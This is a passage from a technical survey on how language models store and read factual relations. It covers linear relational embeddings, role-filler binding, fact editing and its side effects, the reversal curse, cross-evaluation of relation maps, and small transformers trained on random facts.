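(f₁′ − f₁)(u₁·uⱼ)/(u₁·u₁)

to what the model reads from any other role j. In the example, u₁·u₂ is −1 and u₁·u₁ is 2, so the birthplace gains −½ of tuba − trumpet. The damage disappears for every role only if u₁ is orthogonal to all the other unbinding vectors, and this happens exactly when r₁ is orthogonal to all the other roles.

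A pseudoinverse edit could thus cause side effects even in a model that is a perfect role–filler system. These side effects would be a multiple of the difference between the old and new instruments. The multiple would depend only on the two roles, so it would be the same for changing trumpet to guitar as for changing piano to tuba. Using the binding edit instead would remove the side effects.

Asking the edited model where Miles Davis was born is one way to tell the accounts apart. If it still answers "Alton", the edit was selective. If it answers "London", where Cat Stevens was born, the edit has probably replaced one person with another. If the birthplace shifts by a fixed multiple of the change in instrument, that would suggest overlapping roles. The probabilities of the answers would be more informative than the top token alone, since the output head could still rank "Alton" first when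 the vector is moderately disturbed.

With LREs for two relations, researchers can also predict, before running an edit, how changing one relation will disturb the other. If W₁ is the matrix for instruments and W₂ the one for birthplaces, editing the instrument changes the birthplace map's output by W₂W₁†(o′ − o), apart from the scale factor. This change is zero if the two maps read from orthogonal sets of directions.

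*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a related result for hidden states that are sums of feature vectors, where each feature is read by a dot product with its own vector, as in Smolensky's self-addressing unbinding. In the paper's upper bound on the error after an edit, the part due to the edit grows with the squared dot products between the edited feature's vector and the others.

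Miller and colleagues then tried to reduce that overlap in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state by adding up a few vectors from a large dictionary, with a penalty on overlapping vectors. After fine-tuning the language model around this dictionary, they could exchange features in a more isolated way with no loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year. Without the penalty, the dictionary vectors overlapped more, so near-orthogonality doesn't seem to arise by default. However, they had altered the model, and their features were not the roles of stored facts.

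### Side effects in pretrained models

Hernandez and colleagues judged side effects only by reading samples of the text that GPT-J wrote after an edit. The samples were fluent. In one, Miles Davis played "guitar live with his band", and in another, Siri was created by Google and had become a success within Google Maps. But fluency doesn't show whether the model still had Davis's birthplace right. The text would also be fluent if the edit had made the model treat Davis as Cat Stevens in every respect.

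*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) systematically measures a closely related kind of edit. It introduces a dataset for testing whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, and applies it to Llama2-7B. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

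The researchers edit the continent of Paris by replacing the part of its vector in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part of Tokyo's vector. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. An exact LRE with β = 1 would give an edit of the same form, with the subspace spanned by the k directions to which W is most sensitive. But the researchers' best methods train the subspace directly on the outcomes of edits, without estimating a relation map.

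Each edit's score is the average of two rates: how often the target attribute changes as intended, and how often the other attributes stay the same. Leaving the model alone would score close to 50 percent, because the other attributes would stay the same but the target would not change. Replacing the entire vector, the benchmark that Hernandez and colleagues' edits matched, scored 40.5 percent on entities not used in training. Editing a subspace trained only to change the target scored 56.5 percent. Also training the subspace to leave the other attributes alone raised this to 60.1 percent, or 65.6 percent when the entities were familiar and only the wording of the prompts was new.

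When the subspaces were trained only on the target, editing any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and time zone as well. Editing the continent changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Training for isolation removed most of these side effects, which shows that Llama's vectors often allow a more selective edit than the one found by training only on the target. So if a pseudoinverse edit also changed other attributes, that would not prove that the attributes are inseparable.

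Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried, as were latitude and longitude. The difficulty with country and language may not be interference, because a model edited to place Paris in Japan could reasonably infer that Parisians speak Japanese. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the same test on sparse autoencoders, treats that inference as an error, so a good edit must move Paris to Japan and keep its language French.

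Latitude and longitude are more interesting because one can't be inferred from the other. Huang and colleagues describe them as the least correlated pair of city attributes they considered, but both are numbers of the same kind. If the model stores them as similar roles that share a code for numbers, the algebra predicts this sort of interference. However, the vector may mainly identify the city, leaving later layers to look up the coordinates. Changing one coordinate would then require changing the city. This less structured explanation would fit the results of linear classifiers trained on vectors from layer 7, which got the latitude right for only 18 percent of new cities and the longitude for 13 percent.

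Selectivity also improved with depth. When a city's country was edited, the share of its other attributes that stayed intact rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, the best layer overall. If GPT-J behaves similarly, the very early layers that suited Hernandez and colleagues' edits of countries and cities are a poor place to look for separate slots.

Selectivity also depends on what the training rewards. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the method with both goals to isolate a city's language, and samples training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes. A subspace optimised this way can show that a selective edit exists, but researchers would have to run the same test on inverted LREs to show that a relation's own map supplies one.

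### Asking the question in reverse

Inverting the instrument map can change which instrument the model outputs for Davis, but it can't answer the reverse question, "Who plays the trumpet?" In Hernandez and colleagues' data, 513 musicians share six instruments, and a function from instruments to musicians can give only one musician for each instrument.

The pseudoinverse still returns a single vector, which at best points towards what trumpeters have in common. Chanin and colleagues use it this way. Ranking musicians by their dot product with the "plays the trumpet" direction could find the trumpeters among them, but someone has to provide the musicians' vectors, because a model given only the word "trumpet" doesn't have them in its hidden states.

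Language models fail to reverse even one-to-one relations such as marriage, which have an inverse function. A model trained on the statement that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone usually can't name Mary Stone's husband. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the reversal curse is a failure of binding. They use "binding" more broadly than the role–filler literature does, to mean connecting pieces of information about one thing into a single concept. In their account, a transformer represents Mary Stone one way in its lower layers, when it reads her name as a subject, and another way in its upper layers, when it predicts her name as an object. The two representations aren't connected, so what the model learns about one isn't available from the other.

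They first removed the problem of names by giving every entity and relation its own learned vector. They then trained small transformers on both directions of each fact for one set of entities and only one direction for another set, and tested whether the models could supply the missing direction. The models succeeded, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98 in networks of 1 to 18 layers. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts under the ordinary training objective.

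Next, Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on the missing direction fell to 0.0 percent for every architecture. They then trained models to predict the vector that the network computes for the object's name, instead of the name's tokens. This forces an entity to have the same representation as subject and as object, and it restored much of the models' ability to reverse facts.

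Performance still got worse in deeper models and when more entities shared each name token. Wang and Sun attribute this to a second problem, entanglement. Suppose that two entities a and b activate the last MLP layer of the name-reading part of the network with patterns α and β (here a vector, unrelated to the scale factor). One step of training with learning rate η on a loss L changes a by

−η(α·α) ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

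The second term is the update meant for b, and it reaches a in proportion to the overlap α·β. So two people with similar names disturb each other's representations during learning, much as overlapping roles disturb each other's fillers during an edit. Replacing that layer with a memory layer, which gives distinct names almost separate storage, improved performance considerably. Widening the network to nearly the same number of parameters as the memory layer helped only a little. Memory layers didn't help a standard transformer that predicted tokens, so the improvement depended on first having consistent representations.

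These experiments support the conjecture for small models and one-to-one relations. The successful design also relied on the researchers knowing where in the network each concept's vector would be. The experiments don't directly test whether a subject's vector is a sum of bound roles and fillers, since a model could perfectly unbind the name of Tom Smith's wife from his vector and still have no link from her name back to his.

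Another way of avoiding the reversal curse casts some doubt on LREs as a measure of how structured a model's knowledge is. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 27 transformers, each with about 206 million parameters, on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they withheld every fact about who someone's father or mother was, which a model could work out from facts about sons, daughters and spouses. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, failed on the withheld facts, but some models trained with more weight decay got nearly all of them right.

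In a successful model, a bilinear score described the relations well. It rates each pair of people by

sᵀMo,

where M is a matrix for the relation and s and o are both hidden states from the same layer. In the middle layers, the right person had the highest score in over 95 percent of cases. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" also worked for "wife", as it should, because swapping s and o while transposing M leaves the score unchanged. And since the score rates pairs instead of computing one answer, it can handle a relation with several correct answers.

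The same model could reverse and combine its facts almost perfectly, but its LREs had a success rate near or below the one in three expected from guessing with only the family name. Kim and colleagues estimated the LREs with the Jacobian method, which can miss linear structure, so a trained affine map might have done better.

Kim and colleagues also edited the models by fine-tuning their weights to give a woman a new husband. In the models that could reverse facts, the answers about the new husband's wife and children usually changed to match, and unrelated facts were better preserved. In the others, the edited fact changed but almost none of its consequences did. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether large pretrained models contain the same bilinear structure, and they doubt that such models store all their knowledge in a single format.

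## Applying one relation's map to another relation's subjects

In a role–filler code, each unbinding operator is specific to one role. But an LRE is named after a relation only because researchers estimated it from examples of that relation. They can test whether it is specific to that relation by applying it to the subjects of other relations and examining the outputs.

### Cross-evaluation

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every relation in a collection, a procedure they call cross-evaluation. It produces a table in which each row is a map, each column is a relation, and each entry is the share of that relation's subjects for which the map gives the right object. For example, the map for the country a city is in might receive the vector for "sushi", and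 "Japan" would count as correct. If each map worked only for its own relation, only the diagonal of the table would contain high scores.

They used the true objects both to train their maps and to score them, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scored maps against the model's own answers. A low score can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the facts. When scored against the true objects, Jacobian maps averaged 0.41 over the original 47 relations in GPT-J.

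For those 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another one. The researchers then assembled 79 relations, many of them chosen to overlap, and the high scores formed blocks:

- Country: the maps for relations such as the country a landmark is in and the country where people speak a language worked on each other's subjects.
- Antonyms: the map for opposites of adjectives also worked for nouns.
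- Gender: the maps for the gender a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic all scored about 0.65 on one another's subjects. On characteristics, the occupation map even beat the map for characteristics.
- Near-identity: the maps for a chip's manufacturer and for the mathematician a theorem is named after were interchangeable, apparently because the answer is often part of the subject's name and the map only has to copy it.

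The scores were zero between blocks with no property in common. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar blocks. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are "property extractors". On this view, the map for "the country this city is in" finds the country associated with almost anything, not only with cities.

Some of the pattern would appear even if the maps made little use of the subject. A map whose offset pushes every answer towards country names can't give correct answers about musical instruments, which would explain the zeros between blocks. A score of 0.65 on gender isn't far above chance, since the only possible answers are "man" and "woman". The researchers had also expected a block for age, but the maps for those relations didn't transfer to each other at all. The age relations have quite different kinds of answers, such as "lamb" for a sheep, "young" for interns and a year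 for a president's birth.

The maps depend on how the subject's vector encodes the property, as well as on the kind of answer. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for occupations, degrees and characteristics and another for named people such as athletes, actors and scientists, even though the possible answers were the same two words in both. GPT-J seems to encode the gender of a named athlete differently from the gender it associates with nursing. A single "gender" role with one unbinding operator would not produce these two blocks.

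Most of the blocks combine relations with different subjects. Each city, landmark or food has one obvious country, so the relations in the country block may differ only in how people phrase the question for each type of subject. A harder test uses two relations that apply to the same subject and have the same kind of answer, such as the inside and outside colours of fruit. The maps for these two relations each did about equally well on both. But they scored only around 0.3, and a fruit can be the same colour inside and out, so this is weak evidence that the maps ignore the difference between the relations.

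### One tensor for all the maps

If the maps have so much in common, storing each one separately is wasteful. For GPT-J, 47 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced the separate matrices with a tensor network, a set of shared arrays that generates a matrix for any relation.

At its centre is an order-3 tensor, a block of numbers with three indices. It is easiest to think of it as a stack of K small matrices, T₁ to T_K. The input is a vector for the relation, computed from its name or the wording of its prompt. A shared projection reduces this vector to K numbers, a₁ to a_K. The network multiplies each small matrix by its number and adds the results, an operation called contraction. Two more shared projections connect the resulting matrix to the language model: P_in reduces the subject's vector to the size of the small matrices, and P_out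 expands the result to full size. The matrix for relation r is then

W_r = P_out(a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + a_K T_K)P_in.

The researchers append a constant 1 to the subject's vector so that one extra column of weights acts as the offset b. Training adjusts only the tensor network to raise the probability of the correct object's first token.

Sharing matrices across relations reduces the number of entries. If K is 8 and the small matrices are 100 by 100, the three projections have 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) = 851,968 entries and the stack has 80,000, about 932,000 in total. Forty-seven separate matrices of rank 100 would need about 38.5 million. In the shared version, every relation has to read from the same 100 directions of the subject's vector and write to the same 100 directions of the output.

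Networks with fewer than one million parameters clearly outperformed both the Jacobian maps and low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. The comparison with the Jacobian maps is uneven, because the networks trained directly on the correct answers while each Jacobian map used eight examples. The matrices are a fairer comparison because they had the same training objective as the networks. The 47 original relations overlap little in cross-evaluation, so near-duplicate relations can't account for most of the compression.

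### The likeness to unbinding

In a tensor product representation, the unbinding vector u for a role gives the weights with which to add up the columns of the stored matrix H. The reading operation for that role is therefore

W = C(u₁E₁ + u₂E₂ + … + u_K E_K)P⁺,

where E_k copies the k-th column, P⁺ recovers the code from the hidden state and C leads to the output. This has the same form as the tensor network, with the relation's reduced vector playing the part of the unbinding vector. In the earlier Miles Davis example, the weights (1, −1) give the matrix E₁ − E₂, which reads "trumpet", and the weights (0, 1) give E₂, which reads "Alton".

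The network is more general than a tensor product representation, though. In a tensor product representation, each E_k does the same thing to a different column, whereas training can make the matrices T_k anything. The T_k could read unrelated features, with no common code for fillers. The compression results therefore show that relations can share an operation that takes the relation as its argument, which is one of the six conditions for unbinding, but not that the operation unbinds anything. Researchers could test whether some change of coordinates gives the trained T_k the form of the E_k.

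As with role vectors, the sharing is informative only if K is smaller than the number of relations. Christ and colleagues tried values from 2 to 100. They also tried passing the relation's vector through a small nonlinear network first, but the versions without it consistently did better at compression.

### New subjects and new relations

On subjects not used in training, the maps from the tensor network had an average accuracy of 0.42 over the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. The network beat that baseline on 49 relations and equalled it on 8. Many of the relations have only 20 to 40 subjects, so individual scores are coarse. The averages show that the maps extract some information from new subjects, but common answers could account for much of their accuracy.

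In the stricter test, the network has to generate a map for a relation it has never trained on, using that relation's vector. When Christ and colleagues held out 20 of the everyday relations, the generated maps did better than always guessing the most common answer on 15 of them. They beat Jacobian maps on 12, although the Jacobian method had used examples of the held-out relation. But the network succeeded only when the training set included a relation so similar that the two maps were effectively interchangeable. For "the country this food comes from", for instance, it could reuse something like the map for landmarks. The network had learned to recognise which group of relations a new one belonged to.

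Arithmetic gave a very different result. The researchers made 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", trained the network on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest, where it averaged 0.96 over three runs. No single property of the number 13 would be enough for this, since 13 has to become 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3". When the researchers replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples but did far worse on held-out pairs of numbers. So it relies on similarities between the relations, presumably because the vectors for "plus 12" and "plus 14" help it work out "plus 13".

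This is the best evidence that one linear operation can serve relations it wasn't fitted to, but it is not evidence of stored fillers. It is implausible that the vector for 13 contains separate slots for 13 + 1, 13 + 2 and so on. A regular arrangement of the numbers is enough for a shared operation to work, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's circle, where each operation was a rotation. A model can therefore have a shared operation that takes the relation as an argument without having stored fillers to unbind. The network mostly failed to generalise on everyday relations, where slots would be more plausible.

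### When the matrix is enough

Cross-evaluation applies one relation's whole map to another relation's subjects, so it can't show whether the matrix or the offset is responsible for a success. This matters because unbinding requires the matrix to pick out the right filler.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* compares the matrix alone with the full affine map on 38 relations from a set of word analogies. In GPT-J, on 14 relations between forms of a word, the matrix alone matched the model's answers 90 percent of the time and the full map 95 percent. On the other relations, which included facts and word meanings, the matrix alone matched 40 percent of the time and the full map 61 percent.

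The study also tried maps that only add a vector to the subject's hidden state. One added the LRE's offset, and another added the average difference between the object's and the subject's states. Neither could reproduce the word forms. But on the relations where removing the offset did the most damage to the LRE, both did fairly well. Llama-7b showed the contrast in four languages (German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese):

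| Relation | Matrix alone (%) | Matrix and offset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 56 | 68 |
| Colour of a thing | 19 | 70 |

Adding the offset to the subject's vector scored 45 percent on colours, well above the score for the matrix alone. The paper interprets this to mean that decoding depends mostly on multiplication for morphology and mostly on addition for colours.

The morphology scores partly reflect how little the map has to change its input. For nouns formed with "-ness", the matrix's top token was the full correct form in 7 cases, the bare stem in 35 and something else in 6. The stem can still count as correct, because the scoring uses only the first token and "righteousness" may begin with the token "righteous". A matrix that mostly copies its input, much like the maps in Christ and colleagues' near-identity block, would therefore score well on these nouns. Plurals are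 better evidence that the matrix does more than copy, because it gave the correct plural in all 42 cases counted, including irregular ones such as "children" and "women".

For the relation that adds "un-" to adjectives, the correct answers begin with only seven different tokens, so an offset that favours "un" can be right without using the adjective. The researchers note that the matrix generally succeeds on morphology, but that relations with prefixes are an exception.

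### Exchanging the matrices

Rohweder and colleagues separated the two parts in a way that bears more directly on roles. They took two relations with the same subjects, kept the offset of one and replaced its matrix with the matrix of the other. One pair was a country's capital and its largest city, tested on the 22 countries where these differ. The other pair was an athlete's sport and playing position, tested on 24 athletes. The table shows how often each combination gave the right answer for the relation that supplied the offset:

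| Relation supplying the offset | Its own matrix | The other relation's matrix | Matrix from "is known for" | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (of 22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (of 22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (of 24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (of 24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

Replacing the matrix for capitals with the one for largest cities, while keeping the offset for capitals, recovered as many capitals as before. The offset alone recovered none, so the matrix was supplying information about the country, but it didn't have to be the matrix for capitals. A matrix estimated from the neutral prompt "is known for" recovered some of the capitals and nearly all of the sports. Multiplying the neutral matrix by another athlete's vector did no better than the offset alone, so the information is specific to the subject.

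Exact unbinding predicts something else. If each relation reads its own slot, the matrix for largest cities should extract Sydney from the vector for Australia whatever offset follows. Writing U₁ for the operation that unbinds the capital and U₂ for the one that unbinds the largest city, the mixed map gives

Cf₂ + c + C(U₂ − U₁)P⁺p,

apart from the scale factor. Here f₂ is the largest city, and everything after the first term is the same for all countries. The capital doesn't appear anywhere, so the map has no direct way to find Canberra.

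The vectors for Sydney and Canberra may still have a lot in common, including something that marks both cities as Australian, in which case a fixed offset towards capital cities could turn one into the other. Approximate unbinding with very similar roles could also work, because each matrix would extract a mixture of both cities and the offset would determine which one predominates. The result therefore doesn't rule out a role–filler code, but it does show that in these maps the choice between "capital" and "largest city" depends largely on the offset, whereas in exact unbinding it would depend on the matrix.

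A simpler explanation also fits, in which the matrix supplies "Australian", the offset supplies "capital city", and Canberra is the token that best matches both. This would also explain why the map for capitals returned Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, since both countries have strong French associations. This explanation resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described.

The experiment is small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the scale factor (β = 3) partly on the same subjects. The result doesn't depend much on which examples are used to compute the offset. Across 500 random sets of reference subjects, exchanging the matrices reduced the average number of correct capitals from 10.7 to 9.7 and of largest cities from 11.3 to 9.3. The matrix for largest cities seems to contain something specific to its relation, because replacing it with the matrix for capitals lost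 more correct answers than the reverse swap. Fathers and mothers would make a stronger test, because both answers are people's names, but the maps for those relations almost never work.

### Two readings of "country"

One of two plausible explanations for the country block is that "country" is a real role shared by several of the researchers' relations. The algebra doesn't require a model's roles to match the relations in a dataset, and a separate slot for "country of this food" would be an odd way to store information. If so, the maps are unbinding operators, and the researchers have given the same operator several names.

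Alternatively, the maps may rely on correlated attributes and carry no role. The vector for "sushi" presumably encodes many associations with Japan, and a map could combine them and add a bias towards country names. It would then return "Japan" even if the model had not stored "Japan" in any slot.

A shared role explains the country block well but does not easily explain the two gender blocks. It could still hold if people and occupations had different gender roles, but adding a role for each exception would make the claim hard to disprove. Correlated attributes more naturally explain both the exchange of matrices and the success of the neutral matrix. For the relations tested so far, the correlated-attributes explanation has somewhat more support, at least as an account of what the maps read.

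Even if the maps carry no role, the model may still represent the relation somewhere else, since it has to respond to the words of the question. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) studied 12 relations in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It reports neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that respond to relations rather than to particular entities. Switching off the neurons for one relation impaired recall of its facts, and several relations could share the same neurons. This partial sharing resembles the blocks in cross-evaluation. However, neurons that respond to what the question is about could be consistent with either reading, because they don't show how the subject's vector stores the answer.

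### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment needs subjects with two different fillers of the same kind, such as people who were born in one country and died in another. The researcher would fit one map for the country of birth and one for the country of death, then test both on new people. The test set should include as many combinations of countries as possible, so that knowing one country doesn't help to guess the other. It should also include people whose names or native languages suggest a third country.

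If birth and death are separate roles, each map should return the country for its own relation, and swapping the matrices should swap the countries. If there is a single "country" role with two fillers, both matrices should return a mixture of the two, as in Smolensky's algebra when one role has several fillers. If the maps rely on correlated attributes, they should often return the third country, which fits the person's name or language. Wrong answers would be as informative as right ones, so the researcher should record which wrong country each map returns.

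Next, the researcher would replace the part of the vector that the birth map uses with the corresponding part of another person's vector. This should change the country of birth but not the country of death or the native language. The test would follow the method of Huang and colleagues, who edited the attributes of cities. In Llama2-7B, they could separate a city's language from its continent, but not from its country.

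*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting neural networks, repeated part of that test on newer models, using a similar score. In Llama 3.1, the best trained subspaces scored 83 percent for continent, 70 percent for language and 64 percent for country, compared with 62, 57 and 53 percent for replacing the whole vector. In Gemma 2, they scored 85, 70 and 67 percent. Edits to the country are still the least selective of the three. But each city is in only one country, so these results can't show whether a model keeps two countries separate.

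Rewording the questions would be a useful control, because a role shouldn't depend on how someone asks about it. Valer and colleagues compared, for example, a question about truth answered "Yes" or "No" with a version answered "True" or "False". Such changes had varying effects on their linear probes.

In a pretrained model, researchers can only look for people whose attributes happen not to follow the usual correlations. Such people may be rare in the training text, and the maps already work less well for people who are rarely mentioned. Training a small model on chosen facts avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues assigned the facts at random, so a map could not succeed by exploiting correlations between attributes.

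## Small transformers trained on known facts

Besides probing pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on randomly generated facts and compared them with a role–filler code they had designed by hand. The networks behaved much as the code predicts. But small transformers can store and bind facts in quite different ways, some of which would give equally good affine maps.

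### Random facts with shared answers

The data had 4,096 entities and between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation randomly assigned every entity an answer from the same 4,096 entities, using each answer exactly once. A training example had three tokens: a subject, a relation and the answer. The network had one layer, in which attention averaged the vectors of the subject and the relation, and an MLP computed the answer from that average. Training adjusted the subjects' vectors along with the network's weights. The researchers tried vectors with 32 to 768 dimensions.

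Because the facts are random, a map can't rely on correlations between attributes. All answers are equally common, so always giving the same one is right in only 1 of 4,096 cases.

### One block per relation

The hand-designed code represents every entity k by a list of 1s and −1s, v(k). A subject's vector is a row of blocks, each containing the code of one of its answers, with a 0 at the end:

s = (v(a₁), v(a₂), …, v(a_R), 0),

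where a₁ is the subject's answer for relation 1, and so on. The vector for relation j is all zeros except for the last number, which is j. Attention adds the two vectors, so the MLP receives all of the subject's answers and the number of the relation.

The MLP then has to keep block j and delete the rest. For each number z in block ℓ, it computes

[z − 2|ℓ − j|]₊ − [−z − 2|ℓ − j|]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into 0. In the requested block, ℓ = j and the expression equals z. In any other block, it subtracts at least 2 from both z and −z. One of these is 1 and the other is −1, so both brackets become 0. Adding up the blocks leaves only v(a_j), and the output head picks the entity whose code matches it best.

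The codes must be long enough to distinguish the entities. Two random codes usually have a dot product near 0, and the chance of a large one falls exponentially with their length. The number of pairs among N entities grows only as N², so a length proportional to log N is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues use 6 log₂ N numbers, or 72 for 4,096 entities, so doubling the number of entities adds only six numbers to each code. At a length of 72, each code has a dot product of 72 with itself, and they prove that a set of codes exists in which no two different codes have a dot product above 54. With R relations, a subject's vector has 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers, which is 1,153 for 4,096 entities and 16 relations.

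A second version of the construction has no MLP and instead selects the answer with attention, using one head per relation. Head j always copies block j from the token it attends to. If the question is about relation j, the head attends to the subject and copies the answer. Otherwise it attends to the relation's own token, whose blocks are all zero, so it contributes nothing. The heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia also copy a fixed kind of attribute, but some of them do so regardless of the question.

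A third version needs only two heads per layer but more layers. The first layer copies all the blocks to the relation's token, and each later layer uses one binary digit of the relation's number to delete half of the remaining blocks. With 16 relations, four of these later layers leave a single block.

All three versions use the same subject vectors, apart from a few extra numbers at the end, and these vectors are tensor product representations. If the blocks are the columns of a matrix H, then

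H = v(a₁)e₁ᵀ + v(a₂)e₂ᵀ + … + v(a_R)e_Rᵀ,

where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The e_j are the role vectors, and the codes v are the fillers. The roles are orthogonal and have length 1, so each is its own unbinding vector, and He_j is exactly v(a_j). Every role uses the same codes, so an entity has the same code as one subject's mother and as another's teacher.

A trained network need not have such tidy blocks. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the slots in a matrix code may overlap, with no clear geometric separation.

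### Linear reading and nonlinear selection

For a fixed relation, the selector is linear on these subject vectors because it copies block j. Its Jacobian at any subject is the matrix that copies the block. An LRE estimated from this network would need no offset or scale factor, and would be exactly the unbinding operator for that relation.

The answer scores can't be an affine function of the subject and relation vectors together. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in London, while another was born in London and died in Paris. Replacing the first person with the second has to raise London's score relative to Paris's for a question about birth and lower it for a question about death. An affine function of both vectors would change the scores by the same amount for both questions. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step that combines the subject and the relation.

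The relation selects what the model reads from the subject through the bracket function in the MLP version, and through the choice of token to attend to in the version with one head per relation. In Smolensky's algebra, it does so by multiplying H by an unbinding vector. Once the relation is fixed, all three reduce to the same matrix. An LRE can therefore show what a model reads from the subject for a given relation, but not how the relation selects it.

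The MLP version takes the relation as an input, but it has a separate group of neurons for each block, so reading a 17th block would require new neurons. The unbinding operation Smolensky described is more general because it works for any role vector.

### Testing the trained networks

The trained networks learned every fact when the vectors had at least 128 numbers, even with 16 relations. At 128 numbers, that is only eight per relation, so the learned code is much more compact than the one in the proof. The researchers then kept eight relations, varied the number of entities from 128 to 32,768 and looked for the shortest vectors that gave 95 percent accuracy. The required length grew linearly with log N, as the construction predicts.

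As a control, they froze the subjects' vectors at random values and trained everything else. The network needed vectors of 512 numbers to learn all 16 relations. With eight relations, the required vector length grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed width, and to √N when the MLP widened along with the vectors. The number of weights grows as the square of the vector length when the MLP widens, so both results are consistent with a network that needs more weights for every extra fact.

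To test linear readout, they used regression to fit one matrix per relation, mapping a subject's vector to its answer's vector, and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. Readout was nearly perfect whenever the network had enough capacity, but was at chance with frozen random vectors.

This result also passes the earlier Paris test for a shared filler code. Each answer occurs only once per relation, so the examples used to fit the matrix never included the right answer for a new subject in that role. The regression used the same vector for an entity in every relation where it was the answer, so the codes in different roles must be linearly related to one shared code.

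To edit a fact, the researchers changed the subject's vector through a low-rank pseudoinverse of the readout matrix, much as Hernandez and colleagues did with LREs. They measured how often the network then gave the new answer and how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of these two rates, which is 0 if either rate is 0. The score was high in all configurations with enough capacity.

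The researchers chose the best rank for each configuration, which raises the scores somewhat. Still, pseudoinverse edits damage other fillers when roles overlap, so the success of these edits suggests that the trained roles were close to orthogonal. Scoring only the top answer would hide small side effects, though.

The transfer test asked whether the network could read facts it had never learned. After training, the researchers froze the network and drew a new random set of answers for every relation. They then rebuilt each subject's vector so that the old readout matrices W₁ to W_R would give the new answers:

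s = (a₁, a₂, …, a_R)[W₁ | W₂ | … | W_R]⁺,

where a₁ to a_R now stand for the vectors of the new answers and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The frozen network answered a substantial share of the questions correctly without any retraining. A network that kept the facts in its MLP would have stayed at chance, and the control with random subject vectors nearly did.

With 16 relations and vectors of 128 numbers, the formula looks for 128 numbers that satisfy 2,048 equations. The rebuilt vectors are therefore a compromise, and some loss of accuracy is expected. Still, unlike most work on LREs, the test includes an explicit operation for writing fillers into a subject, whose results the model can read. It covers new facts but not new relations, so it doesn't show that the network could unbind a role it wasn't trained on.

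Ravfogel and colleagues also made the vectors too short on purpose and classified the errors. If blocks have to share dimensions, the algebra predicts that wrong answers will be the subject's own other attributes. The table shows the results for 16 relations:

| Subject vectors | Length | Accuracy (%) | Errors giving another attribute of the right subject (%) | Median rank of the right answer in errors |
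|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3 | 41 | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6 | 78 | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13 | 81 | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59 | 84 | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99 | 70 | 2 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7 | 10 | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55 | 39 | 7 |

At length 48, the network gave 36 percent of its probability to the right answer and 34 percent to the same subject's 15 other attributes. A wrong answer chosen at random would be one of those attributes only 0.37 percent of the time, so the errors look like mixtures of fillers. The blocks may have overlapped in the subject's vector, or the MLP may have failed to separate them. Both faults would produce the same wrong answers, so the errors can't distinguish between them. The errors of OLMo's map for capitals looked more like general associations.

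A filler in this code identifies an entity but contains none of that entity's own facts, which makes questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" difficult. Reading the wife from x's vector gives her code, not the vector that contains her mother. The network could store the answer to every possible chain in x's vector, but two-step questions about 16 relations would take 256 blocks. It could instead write out the wife's name as a token, which brings in her own vector. In tests with 2,048 entities and 256-dimensional vectors, networks that wrote out the intermediate answers were nearly perfect at up to four steps. When networks didn't write them out, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew.

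### Facts stored in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed the opposite arrangement, in which every token has a fixed random vector and the facts are in the weights. The simplest such memory is a matrix that adds up one outer product per fact:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_Ne_Nᵀ,

where e₁ is now the vector of the first subject and u₁ the vector of its answer. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so multiplying W by e₁ gives u₁ plus some noise from the other facts. The algebra is the same as in a tensor product representation, but the structure being read is the weight matrix. The subject's vector is only the key, and nobody could read an attribute from it without the weights.

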